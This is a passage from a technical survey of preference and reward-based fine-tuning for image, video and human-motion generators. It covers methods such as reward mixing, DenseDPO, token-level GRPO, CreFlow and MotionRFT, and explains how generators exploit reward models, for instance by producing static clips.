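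There are several ways to limit the damage. Clark and colleagues trained on HPSv2, used PickScore as a check and compared three of them:

- Early stopping uses a version of the model from before the end of training.
- The usual KL penalty applies here only to the noise prediction at the last step.
- LoRA scaling multiplies the added weights by a number below 1 after training, which moves the model part of the way back.

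LoRA scaling worked best, and it allows many strengths to be tried after one training run, whereas a KL penalty needs a new run for each strength. Restoring variety was harder. Randomly disabling as much as 95% of the aesthetic predictor during training didn't prevent the collapse, and rewarding differences between pictures made the pictures look overly stylised and lowered their aesthetic score.

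Another option is to mix rewards, so that a picture has to score well on several models at once. Clark and colleagues combined PickScore, HPSv2 and the aesthetic predictor with weights of 10, 2 and 0.05, which they chose by looking at samples, partly because the three gradients differ so much in size. They still scaled the LoRA weights down to 75% afterwards. They also argue that fast reward hacking helps developers see where a reward model needs fixing.

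Mixing works best when the reward models make different mistakes. PickScore and HPSv2 both started from the same version of CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a text, and the aesthetic predictor uses CLIP too. The three probably make some of the same mistakes, so mixing them would give less protection than mixing three independent models. PickScore would also be a less independent check on training with HPSv2.

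## What did time add to the problem in video?

HPSv2, PickScore and the aesthetic predictor have a more basic limitation when researchers apply them to video: they score single pictures. The usual workaround is to score some or all of a clip's frames and take the average. If $q(c,x_f)$ is the image model's score for frame $f$ and the clip has $F$ frames, the reward is

$$r(c,x)=\frac{1}{F}\sum_{f=1}^{F} q(c,x_f)$$

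A reward that averages the scores of individual frames doesn't depend on their order. Playing a clip backwards gives the same reward, so a broken cup that reassembles itself and jumps onto a table scores as well as one that falls and breaks. Sudden changes between frames don't lower the reward either, as long as each frame looks good on its own. A wall can flicker between two shades of beige, or a dog can suddenly appear two metres further to the left, and the clip still scores well.

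Averaging also favours clips that barely move. An average can't exceed its largest term, so replacing every frame with a copy of the best one never lowers the reward and usually raises it. Real movement tends to lower the reward, because motion blur and distorted limbs make individual frames look worse. Prabhudesai and colleagues didn't see this loss of motion with VADER, but it occurred in later work, even with a reward model that scored whole clips.

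### A reward model for whole clips

That reward model is VideoReward, which later papers usually call VideoAlign. Liu and colleagues, who used it in their Flow-DPO experiments, made 108,000 clips from 16,000 prompts with 12 video generators. Professional annotators then compared 182,000 pairs of clips, with each pair made by two generators from the same prompt. They judged visual quality, motion quality and text match separately and could declare a tie on any of them.

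VideoReward is a fine-tuned version of Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model with 2 billion parameters. It takes a clip and its prompt as input and scores the clip on each of the three qualities. The more common design computes all the scores at the end of the input, after the prompt, so changing the prompt can change a clip's visual score. Liu and colleagues placed the visual and motion scores before the prompt, where the text can't affect them.

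The model receives two frames per second, which is enough to follow a person crossing a room, but a glitch lasting a tenth of a second can fall between two sampled frames. Sampling at a fixed interval still gave much better motion scores than taking a fixed number of frames per clip, especially when clips differed in length. With a fixed number, the frames of a long clip are further apart, so the same walk looks faster.

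The ordinary Bradley-Terry formula has no place for ties, so VideoReward uses an extended version with a parameter $\theta$, set to 5:

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+\theta e^{r_B}},\qquad P(B\succ A)=\frac{e^{r_B}}{e^{r_B}+\theta e^{r_A}}$$

The remaining probability is the chance of a tie. Two clips with equal scores tie 67% of the time. If one clip scores 2 points higher, it wins 60% of the time and ties 38%. A model trained with the ordinary formula often gave quite different scores to clips that people had called equal, and reinforcement learning would treat those differences as real.

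The annotators also rated each clip from 1 to 5. A reward model trained on the comparisons was more accurate than one trained on the ratings, regardless of the amount of data. This is probably because people can often see which of two clips is slightly better even when they would give both a 4.

VisionReward, a reward model from 2024, scores a clip using a checklist of yes-or-no questions. A vision-language model answers the questions, and the score is a weighted sum of the answers. A developer can see which answers lowered a score, which is impossible with VideoReward's three numbers. But the checklist can only cover faults its writers thought of, and the accuracy of the answers depends on the vision-language model.

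Liu and colleagues compared the two with each other and with VideoScore, an earlier reward model. They used 26,500 newly labelled pairs of clips from modern generators and an older benchmark of two-second clips. The table shows how often each reward model picked the clip that people preferred, leaving out ties.

| Reward model | Modern clips, overall | Visual quality | Motion quality | Text match | Older clips, overall |
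|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 50.3% | 49.9% | 49.6% | 50.4% | 49.8% |
| VideoScore | 50.2% | 47.7% | 51.1% | 50.3% | 71.7% |
| VisionReward | 67.6% | 59.0% | 61.0% | 61.2% | 72.4% |
| VideoReward | 73.6% | 75.7% | 74.7% | 72.2% | 72.9% |

VideoReward leads partly because the same team designed the benchmark around the three qualities it had trained the model on. On the older clips, VideoReward and VisionReward were almost level, with VisionReward slightly ahead when ties counted. VideoScore did well on clips from early generators but no better than chance on newer ones. Early clips had obvious glitches, and a reward model that learned to spot them has little basis for judging newer clips that lack them.

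Liu and colleagues also warn that generators can hack VideoReward. In some cases, VideoReward kept giving high scores while people saw a marked drop in quality. The researchers blame this on the reward being differentiable, which makes it easy to manipulate. But reward hacking can also happen with a training method that never differentiates the reward.

### Rewards that stop the movement

This method is reward-based velocity matching (RVM), which Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models via Velocity Matching*, tested on images and video. Like DiffusionNFT, it trains on noisy versions of the generator's finished clips. It minimises

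$$\frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[R_i\,\big\|v_\theta-(\epsilon-x_0)\big\|^2+\beta\,\big\|v_\theta-v_{\mathrm{anc}}\big\|^2\Big]$$

Here $R_i$ is the clip's advantage. The second term keeps the network near an anchor $v_{\mathrm{anc}}$, such as the reference model's prediction, though the video experiments mostly omitted this term. DiffusionNFT is a special case of this loss, with $R_i=2r-1$ and an anchor strength of $\eta-R_i$. *Advantage Weighted Matching* makes the same update as RVM when the anchor is the reference model and $\beta$ is constant.

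Because these methods are so similar, much depends on the reward. Choi and colleagues trained Wan2.1, a video generator with 1.3 billion parameters, on three mixtures of rewards. In the second and third mixtures, they replaced VideoReward's visual score with HPSv3, a newer model of human image preferences. The movement column in the table shows VBench's dynamic degree, the percentage of clips that count as moving.

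| Training reward | Movement | VBench total |
|---|---|---|
| None, without guidance | 54.17 | 76.02 |
| None, with guidance | 65.28 | 83.10 |
| VideoReward | 2.78 | 71.04 |
| VideoReward and HPSv3 | 5.56 | 80.39 |
| VideoReward, HPSv3 and tracking | 75.00 | 84.13 |

Training on VideoReward alone made almost every clip static. Adding HPSv3 left nearly all the movement missing but raised the VBench total above that of the untrained model without guidance, so the total alone would have made this training look successful.

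Both mixtures included the motion-quality score, but that score may not penalise a still clip. A still clip has no jerky steps or limbs that bend the wrong way, and the score may mostly reflect the absence of such faults.

The remedy was a "dynamic-tracking" reward that measures movement directly. It uses optical flow, an estimate of how far the content at each pixel moves between two frames. For a clip of 53 frames, the calculation has three steps:

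1. Take eight pairs of neighbouring frames, spread evenly over the clip, and estimate the flow in each pair with a network called RAFT.
2. In pair $k$, average the speed of the fastest 5% of pixels to get $m_k$. This measures how fast the moving part of the scene travels, even if most of the picture is background.
3. Divide by a threshold $\tau$, cap the result at 1 and average over the pairs:

$$r_{\mathrm{track}}=\frac{1}{8}\sum_{k=1}^{8}\min\Big(\frac{m_k}{\tau},\,1\Big)$$

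The threshold depends on the resolution. At the 480 × 832 pixels used for Wan2.1, it is 11.25 pixels per frame, fast enough for an object to cross the picture in about five seconds. If the fastest pixels move 4.5 pixels between every pair of frames, the reward is 0.4.

The full mixture gives text match a weight of 1.5, motion quality 1.0 and tracking 0.7, plus small terms for HPSv3. In an invented example that leaves out the HPSv3 terms, a still clip scores 0.8 for text match, 0.9 for motion quality and 0 for tracking, while a moving clip scores 0.8, 0.6 and 0.8. The still clip's total is 1.20 + 0.90 = 2.10, and the moving clip's is 1.20 + 0.60 + 0.56 = 2.36. Without tracking, the still clip would score higher, 2.10 to 1.80, and training would make still clips more likely.

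The collapse in movement is too large to be caused by the way it was measured, but the size of the recovery is less certain. VBench's movement test also applies RAFT to the fastest pixels, so the tracking reward trains the model on nearly the same measure. The movement score counts towards VBench's total, so a higher movement score raises the total as well. On VBench's semantic measures, the trained model scored 76.28, lower than the 80.64 scored by the untrained model with guidance.

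Optical flow registers both a running horse and a shaking camera as movement. For the image-to-video generator SkyReels-I2V, Choi and colleagues changed the reward to subtract the median speed in each pair of frames, which should cancel much of a steady camera pan. The reward also peaks at 5 pixels per frame and falls to zero at 8, so the model gains nothing from ever faster movement. With the same rewards, the movement score rose from 64.6 to 72.4 under RVM but fell to 47.6 under DiffusionNFT, so the rewards alone don't guarantee more movement.

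### Training for motion quality alone

Someone has to choose the weights in a mixture of rewards. If the tracking weight in the example were 0.3 instead of 0.7, the still clip would again score higher, 2.10 to 2.04.

The SkyReels Team at Skywork AI avoided this problem in *SkyReels-V2* (2025), which describes a family of generators for long, film-like video. They used preference training only for motion quality. They argue that training for semantics, appearance and movement together leads to a poor compromise because nobody has a sound way to weight the three. Other stages of training could handle text match and visual quality. For example, the team trained a captioning model to describe shots and camera movements in the training data, and fine-tuned the generator on high-quality clips before and after the preference stage.

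According to *SkyReels-V2*, movement needed separate treatment because the ordinary denoising loss prioritizes the appearance of frames and does little for coherence over time. Existing reward models were also unreliable for assessing movement because they were trained on clips from outdated generators. The team therefore made new preference pairs for DPO using human labels and deliberately distorted clips, which were known to be worse without paying anyone to compare them.

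The finished system did well in human evaluations, but it also had new captions, new data and a new way of extending clips, so the evaluations don't isolate the effect of the preference stage. A single goal also doesn't remove the bias towards still clips, because if "motion quality" mostly means a lack of visible faults, the easiest way to improve it is to generate less motion.

### Pairs that move alike

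The bias towards less motion may start with the people who label the clips. Wu, Kag and colleagues (2025), in *DenseDPO*, point out that video generators are good at clean, slow-moving clips but often distort limbs or flicker in livelier scenes. When annotators compare a nearly static clip without faults to a lively one with a few, they often choose the static one. Each choice is reasonable, but together they train the generator to produce less motion. Wu and colleagues compare this to a known bias in text, where annotators favour longer answers.

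In their first experiments with ordinary DPO, the amount of movement dropped substantially. They point to similar drops in the experiments of VisionReward and VideoDPO. (VideoDPO's pairs came from automatic scores, so human annotators can't be the only cause.)

Their solution is to compare clips with the same movement. Ordinary pairs start from two separate samples of pure noise. Wu and colleagues instead take a real video $x$ and mix it with two samples of noise:

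$$x^A_\eta=(1-\eta)\,x+\eta\,\epsilon^A,\qquad x^B_\eta=(1-\eta)\,x+\eta\,\epsilon^B$$

The generator then denoises both from that point. With $\eta=0.75$ and a 40-step sampler, it would skip the first 10 steps and run the other 30. The early steps determine the large-scale movement, so both clips take it from the real video and differ mainly in details such as the shape of a hand. Annotators can no longer avoid faults by choosing the clip that moves less. Each clip also takes less compute to make because it needs fewer steps.

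DPO on these pairs preserved movement, but the videos looked worse and matched their prompts less well than after ordinary DPO. Wu and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety, since the two clips in a pair are so similar. Rather than pay for more pairs, they got more information from each one.

Because the clips in a pair match in time, annotators can compare them second by second. Over 60% of the pairs had some segments where one clip was better and some where the other was. A single label for such a pair is partly wrong. Suppose clip A is five seconds long and better in every second except the fourth, when its dancer's arm bends backwards. Ordinary DPO trains the generator towards the whole of clip A, including the fourth second.

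DenseDPO gives each segment its own label $l_f$, which is 1 if clip A is better there and -1 if clip B is. Write $e_f$ for the trained model's error on segment $f$ minus the reference model's. The loss is still the average of $\log(1+e^{-m})$, with the margin

$$m=-\beta\sum_{f} l_f\,\big(e^A_f-e^B_f\big)$$

In the example, training moves the generator towards clip A in four of the segments and towards clip B in the segment with the bad arm.

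Wu and colleagues report that DenseDPO, with a third as much labelled data, produced much better movement than ordinary DPO and equalled it in text alignment, visual quality and consistency over time. They say it kept the starting model's amount of movement, so much of the advantage comes from avoiding the loss of movement that ordinary DPO causes. This fits the design, because both clips copy their movement from the same real video, so the generator can't learn from the labels which of two quite different movements suits a prompt better.

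Short segments are also easier for an AI model to judge. General vision-language models did badly at comparing whole five-second clips, but GPT compared segments about as accurately as reward models trained specifically for video. DenseDPO performed almost as well with GPT's labels as with human labels. Using GPT's labels makes the method much cheaper, but GPT's mistakes enter the training data.

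### Finding the frames and regions responsible

DenseDPO uses extra labels to divide credit over time. GRPO has no such labels, so it applies a single advantage for the whole clip to every part of every frame. If a prompt asks for a grand piano and the clip shows a small keyboard in front of curtains, the update changes the curtains as much as the keyboard.

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Level Video Reinforcement Learning*, get the missing information from the reward model itself. Before training, a language model turns each prompt into five yes-or-no questions, such as whether dark sunglasses are visible on the face. Each round of training then has these steps:

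1. The generator makes four clips for a prompt.
2. A frozen vision-language model, by default Qwen3.5-9B, receives sampled frames and the questions. The score for each question is the log-probability that the model gives to the correct answer.
3. The average over the five questions is the clip's reward, and GRPO converts the four rewards into advantages as usual.
4. For each question, software calculates how strongly the score would respond to a small change at each place in the video. The sizes of these derivatives, scaled to add up to 1, form a map of weights.
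5. The update uses the map to decide how much each place counts.

Ordinary GRPO has one probability ratio for each denoising step of a clip. Here, each question $j$ has its own:

$$\rho_{t,j}=\exp\Big(\sum_g w_{j,g}\,\big(u^{\theta}_{t,g}-u^{\mathrm{old}}_{t,g}\big)\Big)$$

where $u_{t,g}$ is the average log-probability of step $t$ within part $g$ of the video, and $w_{j,g}$ is that part's weight. Suppose a video has four parts. Equal weights would be 0.25 each. If the map gives the part with the piano 0.7 and the others 0.1, the piano's share of the update is 2.8 times what it would have been, and each of the others gets 40% of its former share.

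Wang and colleagues make unusual use of reward gradients. They use only the gradients' sizes, whereas VADER passes the gradients into the generator's weights. The direction of the update still comes from comparing finished clips, and the maps don't show whether a place is good or bad. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a failed question can receive a positive advantage, because all five questions share the clip's one advantage. If a clip does well overall but fails the question about the piano, for example, training reinforces the faulty piano.

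They trained HunyuanVideo-1.5 for 100 steps on 64 GPUs and tested it on VBench-2.0, a harder successor to VBench that covers areas including physics, common sense and human anatomy. Most figures are averages of three runs.

| How training divided the update | VBench-2.0 overall |
|---|---|
| No training | 54.09 |
| Equally (ordinary GRPO) | 54.54 |
| By frame | 56.47 |
| By frame and region, smoothed over 7 × 7 patches | 57.08 |
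| By frame and region, smoothed over 3 × 3 patches | 57.69 |
| By frame and region, without smoothing | 55.10 |
| 3 × 3 weights in shuffled positions | 53.70 |
| Weights from DINOv2, an image model unrelated to the reward | 55.48 |

Choosing the right frames accounts for 1.93 of the 3.15 points gained over ordinary GRPO, and choosing regions within those frames adds the other 1.22. On this benchmark, dividing credit over time helped more than dividing it over space. Very fine maps did worse because individual derivatives are noisy. Shuffling the weights removed the whole gain, which suggests that their positions matter, although shuffling also changed how smooth the maps were.

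The gain was smaller with reward models trained specifically for video. With VideoReward, for example, the score rose from 54.18 to 55.54. The gain also depends on a competent judge. When the smallest Qwen3.5 model, with 0.8 billion parameters, was the judge, the generator scored 51.85 after training, lower than before.

Eight annotators judged which of two clips better matched the prompt, without knowing which model had made each one. They preferred the new method in 36.3% of comparisons and ordinary GRPO in 23.3%, and called the remaining 40.4% ties. The new method therefore improved how well clips matched the prompt, but often by too little to notice.

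*CreFlow* (Ni, Li and colleagues, 2026) goes further and leaves most of the video out of the update. It trains a generator that plans robot movements by making a video of a robot doing a task, which a second network converts into commands for the arms. A few wrong pixels where the gripper touches a bottle can make the task fail, even if the rest of the clip looks good. Judges that sample a few frames tend to miss such short events.

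CreFlow's reward comes from rules rather than human preferences. A clip passes only if it satisfies every rule for the task, for example that an object exists throughout the clip or that a drawer opens only while a gripper is holding it. When a clip breaks a rule, the program also reports the frames where this happened. CreFlow combines those frames, across all the clips in a group, with the outlines of the robot and the relevant objects to make a mask, and applies DiffusionNFT's loss only inside it.

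A second loss in CreFlow trains the generator, within the mask, to turn failed clips into the average of the successful clips in the same group. CreFlow can average them because all clips in a group start from the same first frame. This target is risky in principle, because if some successful clips pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, their average goes straight through it.

In the tests, a simulated two-armed robot carried out the commands from the generated videos, with 100 attempts at each of eight tasks. The starting model succeeded 30.4% of the time, DanceGRPO 29.4%, DiffusionNFT 42.4% and CreFlow 53.1%. All three methods used the same rules as their reward. (The abstract of *CreFlow* reports a gain of 23.8 points over the starting model, but these averages give 22.7.) The success rates are stronger evidence than most results for video, because the simulator didn't supply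 the reward and didn't score clips on their appearance.

Ni and colleagues tested the two parts of the method separately on three of the tasks. DiffusionNFT averaged 36.0%. Adding the mask alone raised this to 43.0%, and imitating the successful clips alone raised it to 39.0%. Adding both raised it to 49.3%, a larger gain than the two separate gains combined. Ni and colleagues suggest that without the mask, the averaged clips also changed parts of the picture unrelated to the task. Ordinary DiffusionNFT had a similar side effect and visibly damaged the picture of a dustbin during training.

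Ni and colleagues also used 100 other videos to test how well different rewards predicted success in the simulator. Their rules agreed with the simulator 91% of the time, compared with 74% for a general vision-language model that judged a sample of frames and 65% for VideoReward. VideoReward learned what people like in a video, not whether a robot could carry out the actions shown.

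## What did human motion require?

Text-to-motion models generate a skeleton's movement from a sentence such as "a person walks in a circle and waves". Animators can apply the resulting joint positions or rotations to a character.

Training data for human motion is scarce because recording movement takes a motion-capture system and people who know how to run it. *MotionFlux* (Gao, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports that the standard dataset, HumanML3D, has 14,616 motions with 44,970 descriptions. It adds that motion researchers, unlike those working on text, had no ready-made reward models to use. Human comparisons are appealing here because almost anyone can judge which of two animated backflips looks better, even though few people can perform one for motion capture.

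### Sliding feet and shaking joints

The robots in Christiano and colleagues' 2017 experiments moved inside a physics simulator, which kept their feet from sinking through the floor. A text-to-motion model normally predicts coordinates without a simulator, and small errors in them produce movement that no body could make. In foot sliding, a foot that should be planted drifts along the ground. At 24 frames per second, a drift of 1 cm per frame moves the foot 12 cm in half a second. A floating character's feet hover above the ground, and a jittery character's joints shake from frame to frame.

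*Aligning Human Motion Generation with Human Perceptions* (2024) cites research showing that people detect even slightly unnatural motion, and that the brain has specialised mechanisms for processing the movement of living things.

The automatic scores used to test EasyTune are much less sensitive. Text match can miss a man gliding across the floor while moving his legs, because the motion still fits "a man walks forward" better than "a man sits down". FID measures the motions as a group, so it doesn't show which one is faulty. Measuring the distance from a recorded motion can penalize other valid motions, such as a wave with the left hand when the actor used the right.

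### Two thousand comparisons

*Exploring Text-to-Motion Generation with Human Preference* (Sheng, Lin and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the text methods would work with very little data. The researchers started with MotionGPT, a fine-tuned language model that generates movement one token at a time from a fixed list. MotionGPT gives the exact probability of a motion, so both RLHF with a reward model and DPO apply without the approximations that diffusion models need.

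Six computer science graduate students compared pairs of motions that MotionGPT had generated from the same prompt. They chose the motion that matched the prompt better and said by how much. GPT-3.5 wrote the prompts, because MotionGPT's outputs for its own training prompts were too similar to tell apart. The students agreed with each other on 84% of a sample of 50 pairs.

The dataset has 3,528 pairs, but the students skipped 1,312 of them because neither motion was realistic. Of the rest, they marked one motion as "much better" in 996 pairs, "better" in 607, "slightly better" in 497 and "negligibly better/unsure" in 116. The team set aside a tenth of the data for testing, which left about 2,000 usable comparisons for training. Pick-a-Pic has more than 851,000 comparisons for images.

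The table shows the results on HumanML3D. Variety measures how much the motions for a single prompt differ from each other.

| Method | Text match | FID (lower is better) | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real motions | 0.494 | 0.002 | – |
| MotionGPT before tuning | 0.405 | 0.178 | 3.495 |
| RLHF with a reward model | 0.415 | 0.217 | 3.196 |
| DPO, standard loss | 0.418 | 0.254 | 2.831 |
| DPO, IPO loss (chosen version) | 0.426 | 0.219 | 2.523 |
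| DPO, IPO loss, without LoRA | 0.394 | 0.276 | 3.285 |

RLHF was hard to tune because the reward model overfitted. Its loss on the training pairs fell to zero while its loss on other pairs rose. MotionGPT then generated tokens that earned high rewards but were very improbable under the reference model, so its KL divergence from that model spiked. Removing dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, reduced these spikes, but runs with fewer spikes didn't score better.

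The Bradley-Terry formula contributes to the problem. With one label per pair, the preferred motion wins every time in the data, but the formula gives a win probability of 1 only if the difference in reward is infinite. A reward model that can memorise 2,000 pairs can therefore keep lowering its loss by making the differences larger. As the rewards grow, the KL penalty restrains the generator less.

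DPO has no separate reward model to hack, which is why Sheng and colleagues recommend it. But its standard loss uses the same formula and can overfit in the same way, so they used a variant called Identity Preference Optimization (IPO). If $h$ is the log-ratio of the preferred motion minus that of the rejected one, the IPO loss is

$$\Big(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2,\qquad h=\log\frac{p_\theta(x^w\mid c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^w\mid c)}-\log\frac{p_\theta(x^l\mid c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^l\mid c)}$$

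With $\beta=0.1$, the target for $h$ is 5. At that value, the odds of the preferred motion over the rejected one are about 148 times those in the reference model. Going beyond the target increases the loss, so training does not keep widening the gap.

DPO's lead over RLHF depends heavily on these restraints. With the standard loss, DPO scored 0.418 on text match, compared with 0.415 for RLHF, and DPO's FID was worse. Without LoRA, even the IPO version matched descriptions less well than the original MotionGPT. Sheng and colleagues list LoRA among their settings for DPO but not for RLHF, so the comparison may partly reflect how tightly each run was restrained. The results are stronger evidence for restraining the model when labels are scarce than for using DPO in general.

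Adding labels helped surprisingly little: DPO reached 0.422 with a fifth of the data and 0.426 with all of it. Most of the gain came from pairs marked "much better" or "better", which suggests looking for pairs with clear differences before collecting more comparisons.

Two students also compared the DPO version with the original on 50 prompts. On average, they preferred the DPO version at every sampling temperature from 1.0 to 2.0, even though its FID was worse. They didn't judge the RLHF version. The study covers one generator and six labellers with similar backgrounds, so its ranking of the methods may not hold elsewhere.

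### Pairs from automatic judges

Several later methods avoid the need for human labels. MoDiPO uses feedback from an AI model to build the preference pairs for DPO. *SoPo* (2024) uses "semi-online" pairs, in which the preferred motion comes from existing data and can be a real recording, while the rejected one comes from the model in training and shows a mistake it currently makes. EasyTune's reward model learned from similar pairs, but its rejected motions were wrong search results.

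SoPo assumes in its pairs that a recording is always better than the model's attempt. This assumption is usually safe for realism but less safe for text match, because some descriptions in the dataset fit their recordings only loosely.

MotionFlux takes both motions in each preference pair from the current model. In each round, the generator makes several motions for each prompt. TMR++, a retrieval model, places motions and sentences in a shared space, where a motion lies close to the sentences that describe it. It scores each motion by its closeness to the prompt, and the best and worst form a pair. The generator trains on these pairs for eight passes, then makes new motions for the next round.

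MotionFlux is a flow-matching model, so its loss resembles Flow-DPO's with a constant $\beta$. Since that loss can fall while the model gets worse at the preferred motion, Gao and colleagues add the ordinary flow-matching error on that motion:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}+\alpha\,\big\|v^w-v_\theta(x^w_t)\big\|^2$$

If the error on the preferred motion rises, the second term now rises too. Liu and colleagues had suggested a similar fix for video after their Flow-DPO experiments.

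Three rounds only slightly raised text match, from 0.530 to 0.536, and lowered FID, from 0.086 to 0.078. A fourth round brought no clear benefit. When Gao and colleagues instead kept reusing the pairs from the first round, the TMR++ score began to fall and FID rose sharply by the second round, and the model was much worse by the fourth. With new pairs in every round, both scores kept improving for longer. This agrees with the image experiments in which online DPO beat offline DPO. However, TMR++ both chose the pairs and supplied one of the two scores.

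MotionFlux's lead over other generators may also depend on selecting the best of several outputs. In a separate test, generating one motion per prompt gave an FID of 0.102, and using TMR++ to select the best of ten lowered it to 0.086. The main comparison also reports 0.086 for the model before preference training.

Like the text-match score, a retrieval model used as a judge can detect that a motion includes a glance to the left without detecting whether the feet stay on the floor.

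### A critic for natural movement

*Aligning Human Motion Generation with Human Perceptions* addresses this with a much larger set of human judgements called MotionPercept. Ten annotators answered 18,260 questions, each showing four short motions generated from the same prompt or action label. They picked the most natural motion, following instructions to reject jitter, foot sliding, distorted limbs and body parts that passed through each other. They could answer "all good" or "all bad", but did so only 2.3% of the time. The answers gave 52,563 preference pairs.

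The annotators agreed unusually often. All ten gave the same answer to 82% of the 312 questions used to test consistency, and any two of them agreed about 90% of the time, compared with about 65% for ImageReward's pictures. The strict instructions, qualifying test and repeated quality checks probably account for some of the difference.

The reward model, MotionCritic, learned from these pairs with the Bradley-Terry formula. *Aligning Human Motion Generation with Human Perceptions* reports that MotionCritic's scores match human judgments significantly better than earlier metrics do. In *MotionRFT*, Tan, Weng and colleagues (2026) later retrained the model on a slightly different skeleton and found that it picked the preferred motion in 84% to 85% of test pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

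MotionCritic can also serve as the reward model for training a generator. The method applies ReFL to the diffusion model MDM and alternates these updates with ordinary training on recorded motions. A penalty discourages large changes from one generated motion to the next. The paper reports that a small number of ReFL updates made the motions look more natural to people.

MotionCritic does not receive the prompt, so a graceful walk would score well even if the prompt asked for a jump. The ordinary training updates therefore have to preserve the link between words and movement. *MotionRL* (2024) addresses this more directly by combining an existing model of human perception with two other rewards, one for motion quality and one for text match. It reports improvements in all three.

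### Rules for physical faults

Foot sliding is easy to define, so it doesn't need a learned judge. ReinDiffuse, as Tan and colleagues describe it, uses rule-based rewards to make motion more realistic. A simple rule of this kind finds the frames in which a foot is near the ground and penalises its horizontal movement in those frames. If $C$ is the set of such frames and $u_f$ is the foot's horizontal position in frame $f$, the reward could be

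$$r_{\mathrm{slide}}=-\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{f\in C}\big\|u_{f+1}-u_f\big\|$$

This is a verifiable reward that needs no human labels, but it can be exploited. If the foot hovers just above the height that counts as contact, $C$ no longer includes those frames, and the sliding goes unpunished. A figure that stands still also avoids the penalty. Training therefore also needs a penalty for floating, and probably a reward for following the prompt.

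*Aligning Human Motion Generation with Human Perceptions* argues that nobody can write down every rule of human movement. It gives the example of an arm that twists in a way no elbow allows, which even a good set of rules about feet would miss. Rules and learned critics are therefore useful for different faults.

### One reward model for several formats

Text-to-motion models also store poses in different formats. HumanML3D's format has 263 numbers per frame, including joint positions, speeds, rotations and whether each foot touches the ground. Some generators output only the positions of 22 joints, and others output only rotations. A reward model built for one format can't process the others.

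Converting everything to joint positions loses information. Turning your forearm so that the palm faces up changes the rotation but barely moves the elbow or the wrist. Tan and colleagues measured the effect on a rotation format. Scores computed from the converted positions had a correlation of 0.59 with scores from the original rotations, but the correlation between their gradients was only 0.02. The converted score could still help to rank motions, but it would be nearly useless for working out which rotations the generator should change.

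Their reward model, MotionReward, therefore has a small input network for each format, followed by an encoder that all formats share. A text encoder maps descriptions to the same space, and the closeness of motion and text gives the text-match reward. Two sets of LoRA weights adapt the shared encoder to other tasks. One learns human preference from MotionPercept, and the other learns to distinguish real motions from generated ones. A fourth reward measures similarity to the recorded motion for the same prompt. The total is

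$$R=R_{\mathrm{text}}+0.002\,R_{\mathrm{pref}}+0.002\,R_{\mathrm{real}}+R_{\mathrm{sim}}$$

Tan and colleagues treat preference and realism as secondary goals. The small weights alone don't show how much each reward matters, because the scores may have different scales.

MotionReward predicted human preferences correctly about 86% of the time, slightly more often than MotionCritic. The detector of generated motions is weaker than the 92% accuracy that Tan and colleagues report on the HumanML3D format suggests. The precision and recall they give imply that about 85% of the test motions belonged to one class, so always choosing that class would score about 85%. The detector got about half of the other class wrong.

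MotionRFT trains generators on this combined reward using EasyTune's step-by-step updates and gradually moves from noisy steps to clean ones. The table shows four of these generators. Each format has its own automatic evaluator, so scores are comparable only within a format.

| Generator and format | Text match | FID | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLD, HumanML3D format | 0.504 → 0.593 | 0.450 → 0.101 | 2.267 → 1.638 |
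| MLD++, HumanML3D format | 0.548 → 0.603 | 0.073 → 0.052 | 1.675 → 1.342 |
| ACMDM, joint positions | 0.508 → 0.517 | 0.109 → 0.084 | 2.156 → 1.832 |
| HY-Motion, rotations | 0.445 → 0.499 | 1.258 → 0.985 | 1.789 → 1.601 |

HY-Motion is by far the largest of these models. Wen, Shuai and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *HY-Motion 1.0*, and *UMO* (2026) describes it as a flow-matching model with up to a billion parameters, pretrained on more than 3,000 hours of motion. Its training reportedly included DPO followed by Flow-GRPO. If so, MotionRFT improved a model that had already undergone preference training.

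The size of those gains depends on the evaluator. Text match rose by 12% on HY-Motion, but when a general vision-language model scored rendered motions, the score rose only from 53.98% to 54.42%. The text-match evaluator works much like MotionReward's text score, so part of the larger gain probably comes from fitting to that kind of evaluator. As with EasyTune, the fine-tuned model scores higher than real recordings on matching descriptions, at 0.499 against 0.473.

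The experiment with converted rewards confirmed the problem with joint positions. Training HY-Motion on a reward that received only joint positions raised text match to 0.458, an increase about a quarter as large as the one from the rotation reward.

### Do the goals conflict?

Training might worsen physical faults that the reward ignores. Tan and colleagues tested this on MLD by comparing EasyTune, which used only a text-match reward, with MotionRFT. Both versions estimate the clean motion in one step before scoring it, so the results differ slightly from those above.

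| | Text match | FID | Foot floating | Jitter | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real motions | 0.511 | 0.002 | 0.078 | 0.0219 | 0.0452 |
| MLD before tuning | 0.504 | 0.450 | 0.194 | 0.0101 | 0.0341 |
| EasyTune (text match only) | 0.568 | 0.194 | 0.169 | 0.0127 | 0.0317 |
| MotionRFT (four rewards) | 0.577 | 0.137 | 0.122 | 0.0085 | 0.0357 |

Training for text match alone raised jitter by 26% and reduced movement by 7%, but it also reduced floating, so text match and physical quality conflicted only in part. MotionRFT improved on the original model on every reported measure, which suggests that the two can rise together when the reward covers both. But it also used a new reward model and a new training schedule, so the extra rewards may not explain all of the improvement.

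The jitter column is also hard to interpret, because Tan and colleagues count less jitter as better, yet real motions have considerably more of it than any of the generated ones. Real people may move more abruptly, or the recordings may contain noise. MotionRFT moved further from real motion by reducing jitter, and EasyTune moved closer because its jitter rose. A generator could lower this score by smoothing out a punch or a sudden turn.

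Human preference can reflect text match or motion quality, depending on what annotators were asked. Sheng and colleagues asked which motion fitted the prompt, while MotionPercept's annotators looked for natural movement. In MotionRFT, the predicted preference score rose alongside text match during training, but this score is the reward model's estimate of what people would choose. The human study in the same paper tested EasyTune instead. Five people judged each motion for 100 prompts, and they preferred EasyTune to the original MLD for text match, realism and smoothness over time, even though measured jitter had increased.

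None of these scores shows that a body could perform the movement. A skeleton has no weight or muscle strength, so a character can lean too far without falling over. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that MotionRFT can't guarantee physically plausible movement for real humanoid robots and propose adding a physics simulation.

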